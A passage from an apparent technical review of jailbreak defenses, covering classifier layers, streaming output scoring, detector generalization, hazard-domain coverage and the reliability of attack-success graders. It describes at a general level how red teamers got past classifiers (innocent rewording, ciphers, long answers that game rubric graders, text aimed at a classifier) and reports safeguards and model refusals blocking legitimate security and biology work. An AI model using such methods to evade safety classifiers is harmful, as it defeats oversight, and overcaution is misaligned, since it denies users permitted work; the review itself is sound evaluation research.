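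### The same defenses on red teamers' prompts

In a second test, Sharma and colleagues took a random 10% of the queries that outside attackers had sent during paid red teaming of the earlier prototype and measured how many succeeded as they added each layer of defense.

| Defense | Success on composed attempts | Success on red teamers' prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only model) | about 100%, by selection | about 16% |
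| Safety training | 86% | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | not reported | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | under 5% | 0.5% |

The starting rates differ mainly because of how the researchers chose the attacks. Every composed attempt had already worked on an unguarded model, whereas the random sample was drawn from everything people had typed, including failed attempts. Sharma and colleagues suspect that red teamers also altered their questions to get past the classifiers, until the answers no longer contained the forbidden information. Such an attack fails even against an unguarded model. The second test also had a higher standard for success, requiring half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, while the first required a quarter of its topics.

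Dividing each final rate by the rate with safety training alone gives a fairer comparison. By that measure, the classifiers let through at most 5.8% of otherwise successful attacks in the first test (5 out of 86) and about 3.6% in the second (0.5 out of 14), so the tenfold gap between the final rates mostly disappears.

But the false-alarm rates were far from equal. The second test used the prototype that refused nearly half of all traffic, so its 0.5% comes from a setting no company could use. The second test is more useful for comparing the layers. The input classifier caught about six-sevenths of the attacks that beat safety training, and the output classifier caught three-quarters of the rest. Because the output classifier came second, we can't tell from these figures how much it would have caught alone.

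### Scoring an answer before it is finished

If p₁, p₂ and so on are an output classifier's estimates, token by token, that the complete answer will be harmful, the score that counts at token t is the running maximum:

sₜ = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Suppose the estimates for four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The running maximum is then 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the system stops the answer at the third token. The low fourth estimate makes no difference because the system has already stopped the answer and cannot resume it.

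Sharma and colleagues built this rule into training. Early on, they compared each token's own estimate with the correct label for the whole answer. They then gradually replaced that estimate with the running maximum, completing the switch three-quarters of the way through. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier learns only from its highest-scoring token. They also gave up some accuracy to make streaming simpler, since a design that treats classification as predicting the next word did better in their tests.

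A running maximum can only rise, so longer answers have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each token of a harmless 500-token answer independently had a 0.01% chance of a stray score above the threshold, the system would cut off about 4.9% of such answers. The scores of neighboring tokens are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but evaluators should still measure false alarms on whole answers of realistic length. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's scores over neighboring tokens, which keeps one stray score from stopping an answer.

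Sharma and colleagues examined 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts to find out how much harmful text users could read before the system blocked an answer. The system blocked 96.70% of them. When only the output classifier had flagged an answer, they cut it at the token where the score first passed the threshold and had a language model judge the text up to that point. The model judged that text already harmful in 117 cases.

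Late blocks made up 1.17% of all attempts, which the paper presents as reassuring. But the system left only 330 attempts unblocked, and even if all of those succeeded, late blocks would add more than a third to the number of harmful answers that reach users. The rate of late blocks is also higher among attempts that only the output classifier stopped, because the input classifier blocked many of the others before the model wrote anything.

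Software errors can also cause late blocking. During red teaming of the prototype, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a deployment error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

Some tests don't count harmful text that leaks out before the classifier flags an answer. Cunningham and colleagues graded whole answers for harm in about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, but counted the defense as successful if the classifier flagged the answer at any point, even near the end. They acknowledge that this may underestimate how often attacks succeed.

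### New sources and altered text

Researchers usually split a collection of prompts at random, train a classifier on one part and test it on the other, so the test prompts are new but come from the same sources as the training prompts. Fomin tested classifiers on prompts from new sources, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total. Each dataset in turn served as the test set for a classifier trained on the other 17.

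Fomin measured the results by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. AUC does not depend on a threshold, and it ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. The AUC of the probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.996 with random splits to 0.912 with unfamiliar datasets. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

The likely cause is that a classifier can do well on a random split by recognizing where a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts, so a dataset's style often revealed the right label. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's activations 89% of the time. The gap was still 12.5 points of accuracy on five datasets that mixed attacks with harmless prompts, so single-class datasets explain only part of it. Seven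 standard remedies changed accuracy on unfamiliar data by −1.75 to +0.7 points.

The false-positive rate was no more stable than the detection rate. With the threshold at 0.5, the probe flagged 0.4% of one unfamiliar set of harmless prompts and 17.4% of another, a collection of business emails. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets. A developer who chooses a threshold that keeps false positives under a limit on one collection of harmless text may therefore exceed that limit many times over on another.

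*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with nine sources of jailbreak data, comparing simple classifiers that count words and character sequences (the first three rows below) with neural networks. The table gives detection rates on a random split and on a test set from five sources kept out of the training split. The last column is calculated from the published precision and recall.

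| Classifier | Attacks caught, random split | Attacks caught, new sources | Harmless prompts flagged, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.1% | 6.0% | 0 of 100 |
| LightGBM | 95.9% | 26.0% | about 3 of 100 |
| SVM on words | 95.5% | 27.0% | about 7 of 100 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.5% | 47.9% | about 19 of 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.1% | 66.5% | about 22 of 100 |
| Mamba-130M | 95.6% | 97.5% | about 41 of 100 |

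All six classifiers look nearly equal on the random split. On new sources, the simple classifiers miss most attacks. Lowering the threshold slightly would not have fixed this, because a pipeline built around LightGBM gave 72% of the attacks a confidently harmless score. Some of the held-out sources, such as AdvBench, consist of undisguised harmful requests, so the classifiers faced a different kind of prompt as well as new wording.

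As the last column shows, each classifier that caught more attacks also flagged more harmless prompts, and Mamba-130M flagged about two in five. That casts doubt on the paper's claim that Mamba genuinely distinguishes attacks from harmless prompts on the new sources. Its F1 of 0.981 is little evidence for the claim, because 97% of the test set was malicious and a classifier that flagged everything would score 0.985. An older PromptGuard model did flag all 100 harmless prompts and scored 0.984. Mamba may also have been trained on these sources, since its training data drew on the researchers' jailbreak collection and they scored the same trained version on every test. Including the five sources in Gemma's training data raised its F1 on this test set from 0.795 to 0.997.

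In a third test, Majhi and colleagues altered the characters of both attacks and harmless prompts. DeBERTa and Gemma had almost the same F1, 0.684 and 0.687, but Gemma caught only 56% of attacks, while DeBERTa caught 86% and flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts, by calculation from the published figures. LightGBM had a much higher F1, 0.948, but the researchers had tuned its threshold separately for altered text, which a company could not do for an alteration it did not expect.

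Finished guard models show the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared accuracy on 1,300 prompts from published datasets with accuracy on newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best on published prompts, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B fell from 84.8% to 46.9%, and its older Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, which reversed the ranking of these three models. Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, so readers can't tell from these figures alone which error grew more.

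Attacks change over time even if nobody targets a particular classifier. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 for *JailbreaksOverTime*. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained it every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it then missed 0.3% of attacks over the period, compared with about 4% without retraining.

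That recovery is encouraging where attacks change slowly, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, each combined with different harmful requests, so a detector that catches a template once will catch it again. Piet and colleagues expect retraining to fail against a completely new technique, because the detector would label the new attacks harmless and then be retrained on those labels.

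### What a fixed set of attacks can measure

A fixed set of attacks is easy to rerun, so it is useful for checking whether a new classifier catches more than the old one at the same limit on false alarms, or whether retraining has made a classifier miss a known technique that it used to catch. A high attack success rate on such a set is also strong evidence of a weakness, because real attacks got past the classifier.

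A low attack success rate is weak evidence of safety, partly because an average hides how the failures are distributed. If 100 attack techniques are each tried on the same ten questions and a classifier misses ten of the 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate is at most 1%. Those ten misses could be spread over ten techniques, or they could all come from a single technique that gets answers to every question, which is a universal jailbreak. In their automated test, Sharma and colleagues found no single transformation that got answers to all ten of the test's questions.

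The rate also depends on who assembled the set, as the 86% and 14% for safety training alone show, and neither figure predicts what a particular attacker would achieve. Attacks in a fixed set also cannot be revised in response to the classifier under test. Some of Sharma and colleagues' held-out attacks were designed to defeat classifiers, but the people who wrote them could not see what the final system blocked, revise the prompt and try again, as a determined attacker would.

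## Whether a narrow hazard domain is covered

Every attack in Sharma and colleagues' automated test asked one of the same ten questions, so a good result is only weak evidence of how the safeguards handle the other questions that someone making a chemical weapon would have to ask.

Coverage is the share of the dangerous questions in a domain that a safeguard recognizes:

coverage = dangerous questions recognized / all dangerous questions in the domain

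A "question" here is what someone wants to know, however they word it. A detection rate counts test items, and hundreds of those items can be wordings of the same question. Suppose a domain has 200 dangerous questions and a test set contains 500 wordings of each of ten of them. A classifier that recognized only those ten questions would have a detection rate of 100% on the test set but would cover only 5% of the domain's dangerous questions.

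Evaluators can only estimate coverage from a sample, because nobody has a complete list of dangerous questions. If they draw n questions at random and the safeguard recognizes every one, they can be 95% confident that coverage is at least 0.05^(1/n), which is 74% for ten questions and 97% for 100. Testing more wordings of the same ten questions does not raise the 74%. Cunningham and colleagues gave their red teamers eight questions about four kinds of weapon, an average of two each. Even a perfect result on eight randomly chosen questions would be compatible with coverage of 69%, and evaluators do not choose such questions at random.

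A dangerous question can get past a classifier because the developer's policy never mentions it, or because the policy forbids it but the classifier fails to recognize it. More training on the same policy can fix only the second problem. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a product that browses the web and runs code for its users, lists incomplete policy coverage among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit.

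### From a written boundary to training data

Anthropic's researchers define what a classifier should cover by writing a constitution. Sharma and colleagues published the one for their chemical-weapons classifiers. The half describing harmful content uses a list of chemicals from the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. For the chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, it forbids help under four headings: acquisition, production, formulation, and weaponization and delivery. It also forbids help with evading controls on chemicals in Schedules 1 and 2.

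The harmless half covers ordinary chemistry, such as cooking, batteries and school experiments, and harmless activity unrelated to chemistry, such as gardening. It also covers harmful activity unrelated to chemistry, such as insider trading, which this classifier should leave to other safeguards. Several entries use words from the harmful half in an innocent sense, such as purifying natural gas or release systems for a computer program, presumably so that the classifier can't rely on single words.

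The researchers turned these lists into training data in five steps:

1. A helpful-only model wrote questions for the categories in both halves.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless answers to them.
3. Another language model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
4. The researchers multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording them and wrapping them in known jailbreak techniques, while keeping the meaning the same.
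5. They added a pool of ordinary harmless conversations written by contractors.

The labels come from the constitution, so people do not have to label examples one by one. To cover a new hazard, a developer can add a category and generate more data. But a dangerous topic missing from the constitution's harmful half produces no harmful examples. The classifier may still flag that topic because it resembles one the constitution includes, but nothing in the training makes that likely.

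A classifier can also inherit a different boundary between harmful and harmless content from the model it was fine-tuned from. Sharma and colleagues got the best results from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had only been pretrained, and worse results from versions with further training. They think safety training had taught the model a different idea of harm. For example, it might treat any talk of explosives as forbidden, even though the constitution covered only chemical weapons.

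### Why the harmless half matters

Sharma and colleagues found that adding the harmless half raised robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers trained without it still learned from the pool of ordinary conversations. This is probably because ordinary conversations contain little chemistry, so a classifier trained on them and on weapons questions can tell the two apart by treating chemistry itself as the warning sign. Suppose it gives chemistry homework a score of 0.7 and a disguised weapons question a score of 0.6. To keep false alarms within the limit, the developer has to set the threshold above 0.7, which lets the weapons question through. If training on examples of harmless chemistry brings the homework's score down to 0.2, the developer can lower the threshold to 0.4 and catch the weapons question.

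The researchers also removed the three groups of harmless topics one at a time. Every removal made the classifiers worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. But near misses help only if they are labeled correctly. Sharma and colleagues trained the chemical-weapons classifiers without data from automated red teaming, in which a language model invents new attacks. The supposedly benign examples in that data were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data noisier.

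### The case for narrow domains

A narrow domain has few legitimate users, and a developer can write its boundary down. Both should make it easier to cover.

Chemical weapons fit this description better than most hazards because governments have agreed on a list, though some dangerous chemicals may not be on it. Even if a domain has few legitimate users, there can be many just outside it, as the classifiers' false alarms on graduate-level chemistry questions showed.

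Cyber misuse fits this kind of evaluation much worse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tasks in which a security worker builds a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of them under its ordinary safeguards and 92% under the settings that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Nearly all the failures under ordinary safeguards were therefore caused by those safeguards, including the model's own refusals, which blocked work that OpenAI wants to support. The boundary between permitted and prohibited help is also hard to write as a list of questions. Even complete coverage of single questions would not catch an attack that a user has split into permissible steps.

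### A test on bomb-making

Wang and colleagues tested this idea directly in their December 2024 bomb-making study. The models and classifiers they used are now old, but the study is still useful because they defined failure strictly.

An answer counted as a failure only if it met three conditions. It had to contain accurate, specific technical information well beyond a basic encyclopedia description. The information had to be new, not a repetition of what the user had typed. And the whole conversation had to be complete enough for a middle-school student to build a device that could easily kill someone. The researchers excluded firearms, nuclear weapons, and devices that kill by fire or poison. Many studies judge answers harmful by much looser criteria, so a safeguard had an easier task here than in most tests.

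Even in a narrow domain, all seven safety-trained chat models could be jailbroken, as could three versions of GPT-3.5 that Wang and colleagues had trained to refuse thousands of known attacks. The table shows the share of ordinary requests that each classifier would have to refuse to stop every successful attack. A classifier counts as broken if that share is above 5%.

| Classifier | Published jailbreaks | Automatically rewritten prompts | Questions about one device | Text aimed at the classifier | Suffixes found by search |
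|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, short instructions | 0% | 5.83% | 21.73% | 37.88% | 38.26% |
| Llama Guard 2, full instructions | 0% | 6.45% | 18.26% | 36.52% | 23.47% |
| HarmBench, based on Mistral | 0% | 0.35% | 96.39% | 30.68% | 100% |
| HarmBench, based on Llama | 0% | 0.25% | 6.08% | 65.09% | 30.56% |
| HarmBench, based on GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0.24% | 100% | not tested |
| Wang and colleagues' own | 100% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

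The third column of results is the most informative about coverage. The researchers had found through manual testing that models would readily explain how to make one kind of improvised device. They adapted the wording to each model and graded ten answers from each. Every safety-trained model failed in at least two of the ten, and GPT-4o failed in all ten. The three specially trained versions of GPT-3.5 resisted the published jailbreaks and the automatically rewritten prompts, but failed here in one, five and six of their ten answers. The wording of the request played some part, but the models also seem not to have treated this device as forbidden at all, which training on more disguised versions of familiar questions would not have fixed.

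The classifier based on GPT-4o did recognize the device, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its more capable underlying model. The same classifier failed completely when the answer contained text written to mislead it. A classifier can be good at recognizing a subject but bad at resisting manipulation, or the reverse.

Wang and colleagues built their own early exchange classifier, also on GPT-4o. It worked through a checklist that began with signs of manipulation, and a separate program blocked the answer if any check was positive or if the classifier's reply was not in the expected format. It withstood the attacks that had broken the others. But one published, human-written jailbreak beat it consistently, and because the classifier had no adjustable threshold, its score was 100%.

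That score makes the classifier look worse than it was, since it failed on only one of 321 published jailbreaks. Its low scores probably overstate its robustness, though. The researchers had refined its instructions after volunteers made more than 3,000 attempts to break it. Six succeeded, including one about the same device, so the classifier was not being tested on a new device. The researchers also used this classifier to decide which automatically rewritten prompts had drawn harmful answers from systems guarded by the other classifiers, so an attack that fooled both the guarding classifier and this one would not have been counted.

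Wang and colleagues blamed the remaining failure on the limits of writing a classifier's instructions by hand and suggested fine-tuning instead. Two months later, an Anthropic team that included several of them published the first constitutional classifiers, which were fine-tuned.

### Some questions are much easier to get answered

The prototype of those classifiers blocked answers to some questions more reliably than others. Anthropic paid outside testers to attack it with ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and received 113 reports of jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. By that measure, four reports contained a successful answer to the most resistant question, and more than 30 contained one to the easiest.

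Uneven coverage is one possible reason for this gap. Some questions may also be easier to reword innocently because their answers overlap more with ordinary science. Sharma and colleagues found that innocent rewording was one of the two main strategies in the most serious reports. The guarded model may also have known more about some subjects, or the grading may have been more generous for some questions. The published counts aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

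The choice of questions can change a result a great deal. With the same classifier and attackers, about 4% of reports would have succeeded on a typical question if all ten questions had been like the most resistant one, and more than a quarter if all had been like the easiest. Cunningham and colleagues changed their target questions between rounds of red teaming, so the questions may explain some of the difference between the systems tested in those rounds.

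Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a malicious person would need answered. In OpenAI's more detailed method, staff and outside experts mapped the stages of making a biological weapon and picked out critical steps. A step is critical if an attacker can't skip it without serious delay, several types of attacker would face it, and AI could play a central role in helping with it.

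This approach rightly gives some questions more weight than others. Suppose a process has ten essential steps, and a safeguard recognizes questions about only one of them. Its coverage is 10%, but it stops the whole process if nobody can complete that step without help from the model. A safeguard that recognizes questions about the other nine steps has 90% coverage, but it stops nobody if a library has the answers to those questions.

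The method's weakness is that it depends on the experts being right about which steps are hard. OpenAI acknowledges that its analysis rests on assumptions about attackers' motives, resources and effort. A sensible test would therefore combine questions about critical steps with a larger random sample from the whole domain. The developer would report the result for each question separately, which it could do without printing the questions.

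### Dual-use questions on the boundary

OpenAI sorts biology content into three groups, according to how far legitimate and dangerous uses overlap:

- Biological weaponization is help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use.
- High-risk dual-use biology is practical help with designing, modifying, growing or deploying an agent that can reproduce itself, some of which researchers need for vaccines and medicines.
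- Low-risk dual-use biology is general explanation that would not directly enable anyone to carry out an experiment.

OpenAI trained the model behind ChatGPT agent to refuse everything in the weaponization group and to withhold detailed, practical help on dual-use topics.

Deciding whether high-risk dual-use questions count as dangerous can change a coverage figure more than improving the classifier does. Suppose a domain has 40 weaponization questions, of which a safeguard flags 38, and 160 high-risk dual-use questions, of which it flags 80. Its coverage is 95% if only the weaponization questions count as dangerous and 59% if both groups do.

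This problem came up when OpenAI had biologists attack ChatGPT agent before its release. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded the company's internal thresholds for biological risk. OpenAI says it either fixed the issue or decided, after manual review, that the content was allowed. Someone with a stricter policy would have counted the allowed answers as failures. OpenAI concedes that experts do not fully agree on where to draw the boundary, and that some high-risk content may get through as a result. It considers this risk acceptable because its policy leans toward refusing too much.

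By September 2026, the boundary also depended on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to decline a wider range of dual-use biology requests under a stricter setting for high-risk situations. Vetted life-science organizations can apply for a looser setting. A coverage figure for such a model applies only to the setting the evaluators used.

### What OpenAI publishes about its filters

In ChatGPT agent, a fast classifier first decides whether a piece of text concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which of the three groups the text belongs to and whether the user may see it. This cascade checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI treated the product as high-risk for both biology and chemistry, but it describes the fast classifier as looking only for biology.

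Astra's version has the same basic structure, a topic filter followed by a reasoning model, and also covers chemistry and cyber misuse. For higher-risk uses, it includes probes that can pause an answer while another model checks whether the content is harmful.

The table gives figures from OpenAI's two system cards. BioTIER is a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization that examined the models together with their safeguards. The last two rows are for Astra without any classifier.

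| System | Measure | Test set | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, topic classifier | Biology content detected | Text resembling ordinary traffic, with machine-made labels | 96.0% (precision 73.7%) |
| ChatGPT agent, reasoning model | Weaponization and high-risk dual-use content detected | Difficult cases labeled by biologists | 83.8% (precision 64.7%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | Requests correctly refused; benign requests allowed | BioTIER | 66.2%; 99% |
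| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | Requests correctly refused; benign requests allowed | BioTIER | 82.9%; 95.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | Safe responses to severe and to dual-use biology requests | Synthetic, red-team and real prompts | 99.8%; 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | Attacks refused: severe biology; cyber | Prompts that AI attackers wrote to break earlier models | 98.2%; 91.5% |

The 96.0% is the share of all biology content that the first stage passes on, and most of that content is harmless. OpenAI set the threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content. The figure would be a good estimate of the share of dangerous content passed on only if the classifier missed dangerous and harmless biology equally often, which the test did not measure.

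The 83.8% is closer to a detection rate for dangerous content, but OpenAI made the test difficult on purpose by including jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. The technology site Nerdschalk reported a block rate of 98.7% for the biology and chemistry monitor on OpenAI's earlier models o3 and o4-mini. A test set built from past failures will produce a lower score than one that isn't, even for the same monitor, so the two figures don't show that the later monitor was worse.

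BioTIER comes closest to measuring coverage, because it sorts requests by how dangerous the subject is rather than by the technique used to disguise them. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, it contains benign, dual-use and high-risk prompts, and the best models correctly refuse over 90% of the high-risk ones. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio marked for refusal, but those may include dual-use requests, so its result is not necessarily below that standard. The other 17.1% were not all dangerous failures. SecureBio noted in its assessment of Sol that the answers a model gives can vary a lot in risk.

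Astra refused 16.7 percentage points more of the marked requests than Sol did, but it also refused 4.7% of benign requests, compared with 1% for Sol. Much of the gain may therefore come from refusing more requests of every kind. As a rough calculation, if the scores of harmful and benign requests followed bell curves of the same width, Sol would refuse about 86% of the marked requests with its threshold adjusted to refuse 4.7% of benign ones, slightly more than Astra's 82.9%. The figures are therefore no evidence that Astra's safeguards distinguish harmful from benign requests better than Sol's. They don't prove that Astra's are worse either, because the assumption is crude and OpenAI does not give the number of prompts.

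The figures for Astra alone also vary by domain, which is consistent with the argument for narrow domains. The model refused 98.2% of attacks in the most severe biology category and 91.5% of those about cyber misuse. The two sets of attacks also differed, so the gap is only suggestive evidence of uneven coverage.

None of the figures in the table is for chemistry alone. For the ChatGPT agent monitor, OpenAI also left out the size of the test sets and the share of harmful items in them, so readers can't convert the published precision into a false-positive rate. OpenAI didn't break the results down by stage of weapon-making either, though its own list of critical steps offered a natural way to do so. A detection rate of 83.8% could mean that the monitor missed about one harmful item in six at every stage, or that it caught nearly everything at most stages and very little at one.

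## Deciding whether an attack succeeded

An attack success rate depends on the grader, or judge, that decides which answers were harmful. The grader is usually another language model, because test runs produce thousands of answers, too many for people to read.

Graders make mistakes in both directions. If a grader recognizes a share s of the real successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures as successes, then:

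reported rate = true rate × s + (1 − true rate) × f

As a safeguard improves, grading mistakes make up a larger share of the successes recorded against it. Suppose a grader recognizes 90% of successful attacks but also counts 2% of failed attacks as successes. If 80% of attacks on an unguarded model succeed, the reported rate would be 72.4%. If a safeguard then cut the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would be 2.4%, almost five times too high, and about four in five of the recorded successes would be false. The true rate would have fallen by a factor of 160, but the reported rate by a factor of only about 30.

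### Rubric grading

A model can comply with a request and still give no useful information. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared each answer with what a model without safeguards would have written. Their procedure has six steps:

1. A helpful-only model answers the plain question five times, with no jailbreak.
2. A language model picks out the main points of each answer, usually 8 to 18, and lists phrases that would show that an answer covers each point. It leaves out words from the question, common knowledge and warnings about danger, because an answer shouldn't earn points for those.
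3. It merges the five lists into one rubric, keeping the points that most of the answers share.
4. The researchers calculate how many of these points an unguarded answer covers on average. It is typically about two-thirds of them.
5. A language model grades the answer that the attacker obtained. Each point counts once, however many of its phrases appear.
6. The researchers compare that score with a set fraction of the unguarded average.

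For example, suppose a company forbids its model to explain how to bake sourdough bread. The rubric has 12 points, including feeding the starter (the live culture that makes the dough rise), the amount of salt and the oven temperature. The five unguarded answers score 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9, so the average is 8.

In the bounty program, in which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its prototype, an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half the unguarded average. In the automated test, an answer needed at least a quarter of that average and no fewer than two points, and another language model then had to confirm that it addressed the original question. The table applies both standards to two invented answers.

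| | Short sourdough recipe | Long essay on bread in general |
|---|---|---|
| Points covered | Starter, salt, oven temperature | Flour, salt, kneading, rising time, oven temperature |
| Score | 3 | 5 |
| At least half the average (4 points) | No | Yes |
| At least a quarter of the average (2 points) | Yes | Yes |
| Answers the original question | Yes | No |
| Result under the bounty's rules | Failure | Success |
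| Result under the automated test's rules | Success | Failure |

The automated test has the lower pass mark, but it can still reject an answer that the bounty program would have paid for. Sharma and colleagues report that the grader marked fewer harmless answers as harmful when they separated the scoring from the final verdict. They did not use the final verdict in the bounty program.

Counting points also has weaknesses. Nobody can bake sourdough without a starter, but the rubric gives the starter no more weight than the salt. A correct but unusual method would score badly, because the rubric includes only what most of the unguarded answers share. And if the helpful-only model consistently gets the oven temperature wrong, an answer earns points for repeating the mistake.

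The results depend heavily on the pass mark. In the bounty program, nine reports contained passing answers to more than six of the ten questions when the pass mark was half the detail an unguarded model would give, but none did for more than five questions when full detail was required.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues kept the half-score standard and called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it met that standard on more than five of eight questions. Grading errors add up across questions. A grader that independently missed each good answer 10% of the time would recognize all eight answers from a perfect universal jailbreak only 43% of the time. Letting attackers resubmit, as the prototype's bounty program did once per report, makes failing to recognize a successful jailbreak less likely.

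### Putting disguised answers into plain language

A rubric grader looks for particular content, so an answer in a cipher or an agreed code could score zero even if the attacker can decode it in seconds. For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues had a language model read the attacker's prompt and decide whether it might produce an answer in something other than plain English. If so, the model wrote instructions for decoding the answer. Another model call followed those instructions, and the grader scored the decoded text.

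The decoder needs the prompt because some disguised answers, such as those in an agreed code, make no sense without it.

Decoding can also introduce errors. If the decoder fails, a successful attack is counted as a failure. If it fills gaps from its own knowledge, the attacker gets credit for information the answer didn't contain. In the bounty program, participants submitted their own decoded versions, although they had a financial interest in the score. When a report passed on at least two questions, Anthropic retrieved the original exchanges and graded them again to check that they matched the report.

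### Scoring points without doing harm

Anthropic paid bounty participants according to how many of their answers passed grading and told them which ones did, so participants had a reason to target the grader as well as the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues found two main ways of targeting the grader in the most serious reports. Some attackers replaced the forbidden question with a harmless one whose answer used similar terms, and others got the model to write at great length.

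Longer responses tend to score higher because the rubric adds points for relevant content and deducts none for irrelevant content. Suppose each page of general technical writing has a 10% chance of touching on each point on a 12-point rubric. One page would score 1.2 points on average, and five pages would score 4.9, enough to pass in the sourdough example.

In one example from the paper, an answer to a harmless version of a question scored 8 out of 12, while a model without safeguards scored 10 for its answer to the real question. The researchers read both answers and judged the harmless one to be much less useful for the forbidden task. They concluded that the weakest part of their system appeared to be the grading, not the safeguards.

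That conclusion favors Anthropic, and it rests on the researchers' own reading of the reports. They don't say how many of the successes carried little harm. Someone who rewords a question also still knows what they really want, and a person with laboratory training might be able to apply a general method to the forbidden task. A novice would find that much harder, and the study was mainly concerned with novices. Undeserved points don't undermine the main result, because they can only add successes, and even with them no report answered all ten questions.

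### When the judge changes

Many researchers use simpler graders than Anthropic's. One of the simplest graders checks whether an answer begins with a stock refusal phrase and counts any other answer as a successful attack, even gibberish. Other researchers ask a language model whether the answer complies with the request, or train a classifier on answers that people have labeled.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared six judges with the majority vote of three expert annotators on 100 prompts and responses. A sample of that size can identify a bad judge, but it can't show how a judge will perform on attacks and models outside the sample.

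A simple judge can badly misstate how often attacks succeed. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven small open models with 250 attack prompts each. Its rule-based judge counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. By that measure, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. With a second judge, a language model that read the content of the answers, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

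The original gap between the two models was 60 answers, and most of it came from punctuation. The judge's list of refusal phrases contained only straight apostrophes, while Llama-3.1-8B often wrote curly ones, so the judge counted at least 49 of its refusals as successful attacks. The judge also counted many garbled answers as successes, because a model that fails to decode a disguised request can still write more than the judge's threshold of 50 characters.

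Similar average attack success rates are weak evidence that two judges agree. Across all seven models, the two judges averaged 27.0% and 29.1%, but they ranked the models differently. The rule-based judge rated Llama-3.1-8B the most vulnerable. The content judge rated Mistral-7B the most vulnerable by a wide margin, at 62.0%, compared with 39.6% under the rule-based judge.

The content judge isn't a reliable reference either. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet validated it against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. The judge read only the first 500 characters of each answer, and Phi-4, the model used as the judge, was also one of the seven models being tested. After seeing the judge's results, they decided to count answers it labeled partly harmful as successes. Counting only answers labeled fully harmful would have lowered the overall success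 rate from 29.1% to 2.6%. The disappearance of the gap is still convincing, because the apostrophe error explains most of it whether or not the content judge is reliable.

Replacing one language model judge with another can matter just as much. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, reports that two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for each of two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that its judges' verdicts on individual answers were only moderately correlated, and warns against treating any single judge's success rate as the truth.

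*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) has the largest difference between judges. It used three small language models, with the same brief instructions, to judge whether answers complied with requests. For one attack, the reported success rate was 6% with one judge, 10% with another and 88% with the third. Each judge also guided the attacks in its own run, so some of the difference may come from the answers rather than the judging.

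Judges don't always disagree this much. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o with a small Claude model on 3,150 answers to harmful requests in ten languages. GPT-4o labeled 417 (about 13%) unsafe, and the Claude model labeled 478 (about 15%). On a separate sample of 300 answers, people labeled 136 unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150. These are only totals, so the judges may have disagreed about individual answers more than the figures suggest. Also, most of the 3,150 answers were safe, and judges tend to agree about plain refusals.

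### Graders that refuse to grade

A language model used as a grader has usually had safety training, and it sometimes refuses to assess harmful text. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) met this problem in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, which tested whether combined safeguards fail on the same attacks. Their grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 answers. They sent those answers to a second grader from a different developer, which judged that the attack had succeeded in 167 of them (70%).

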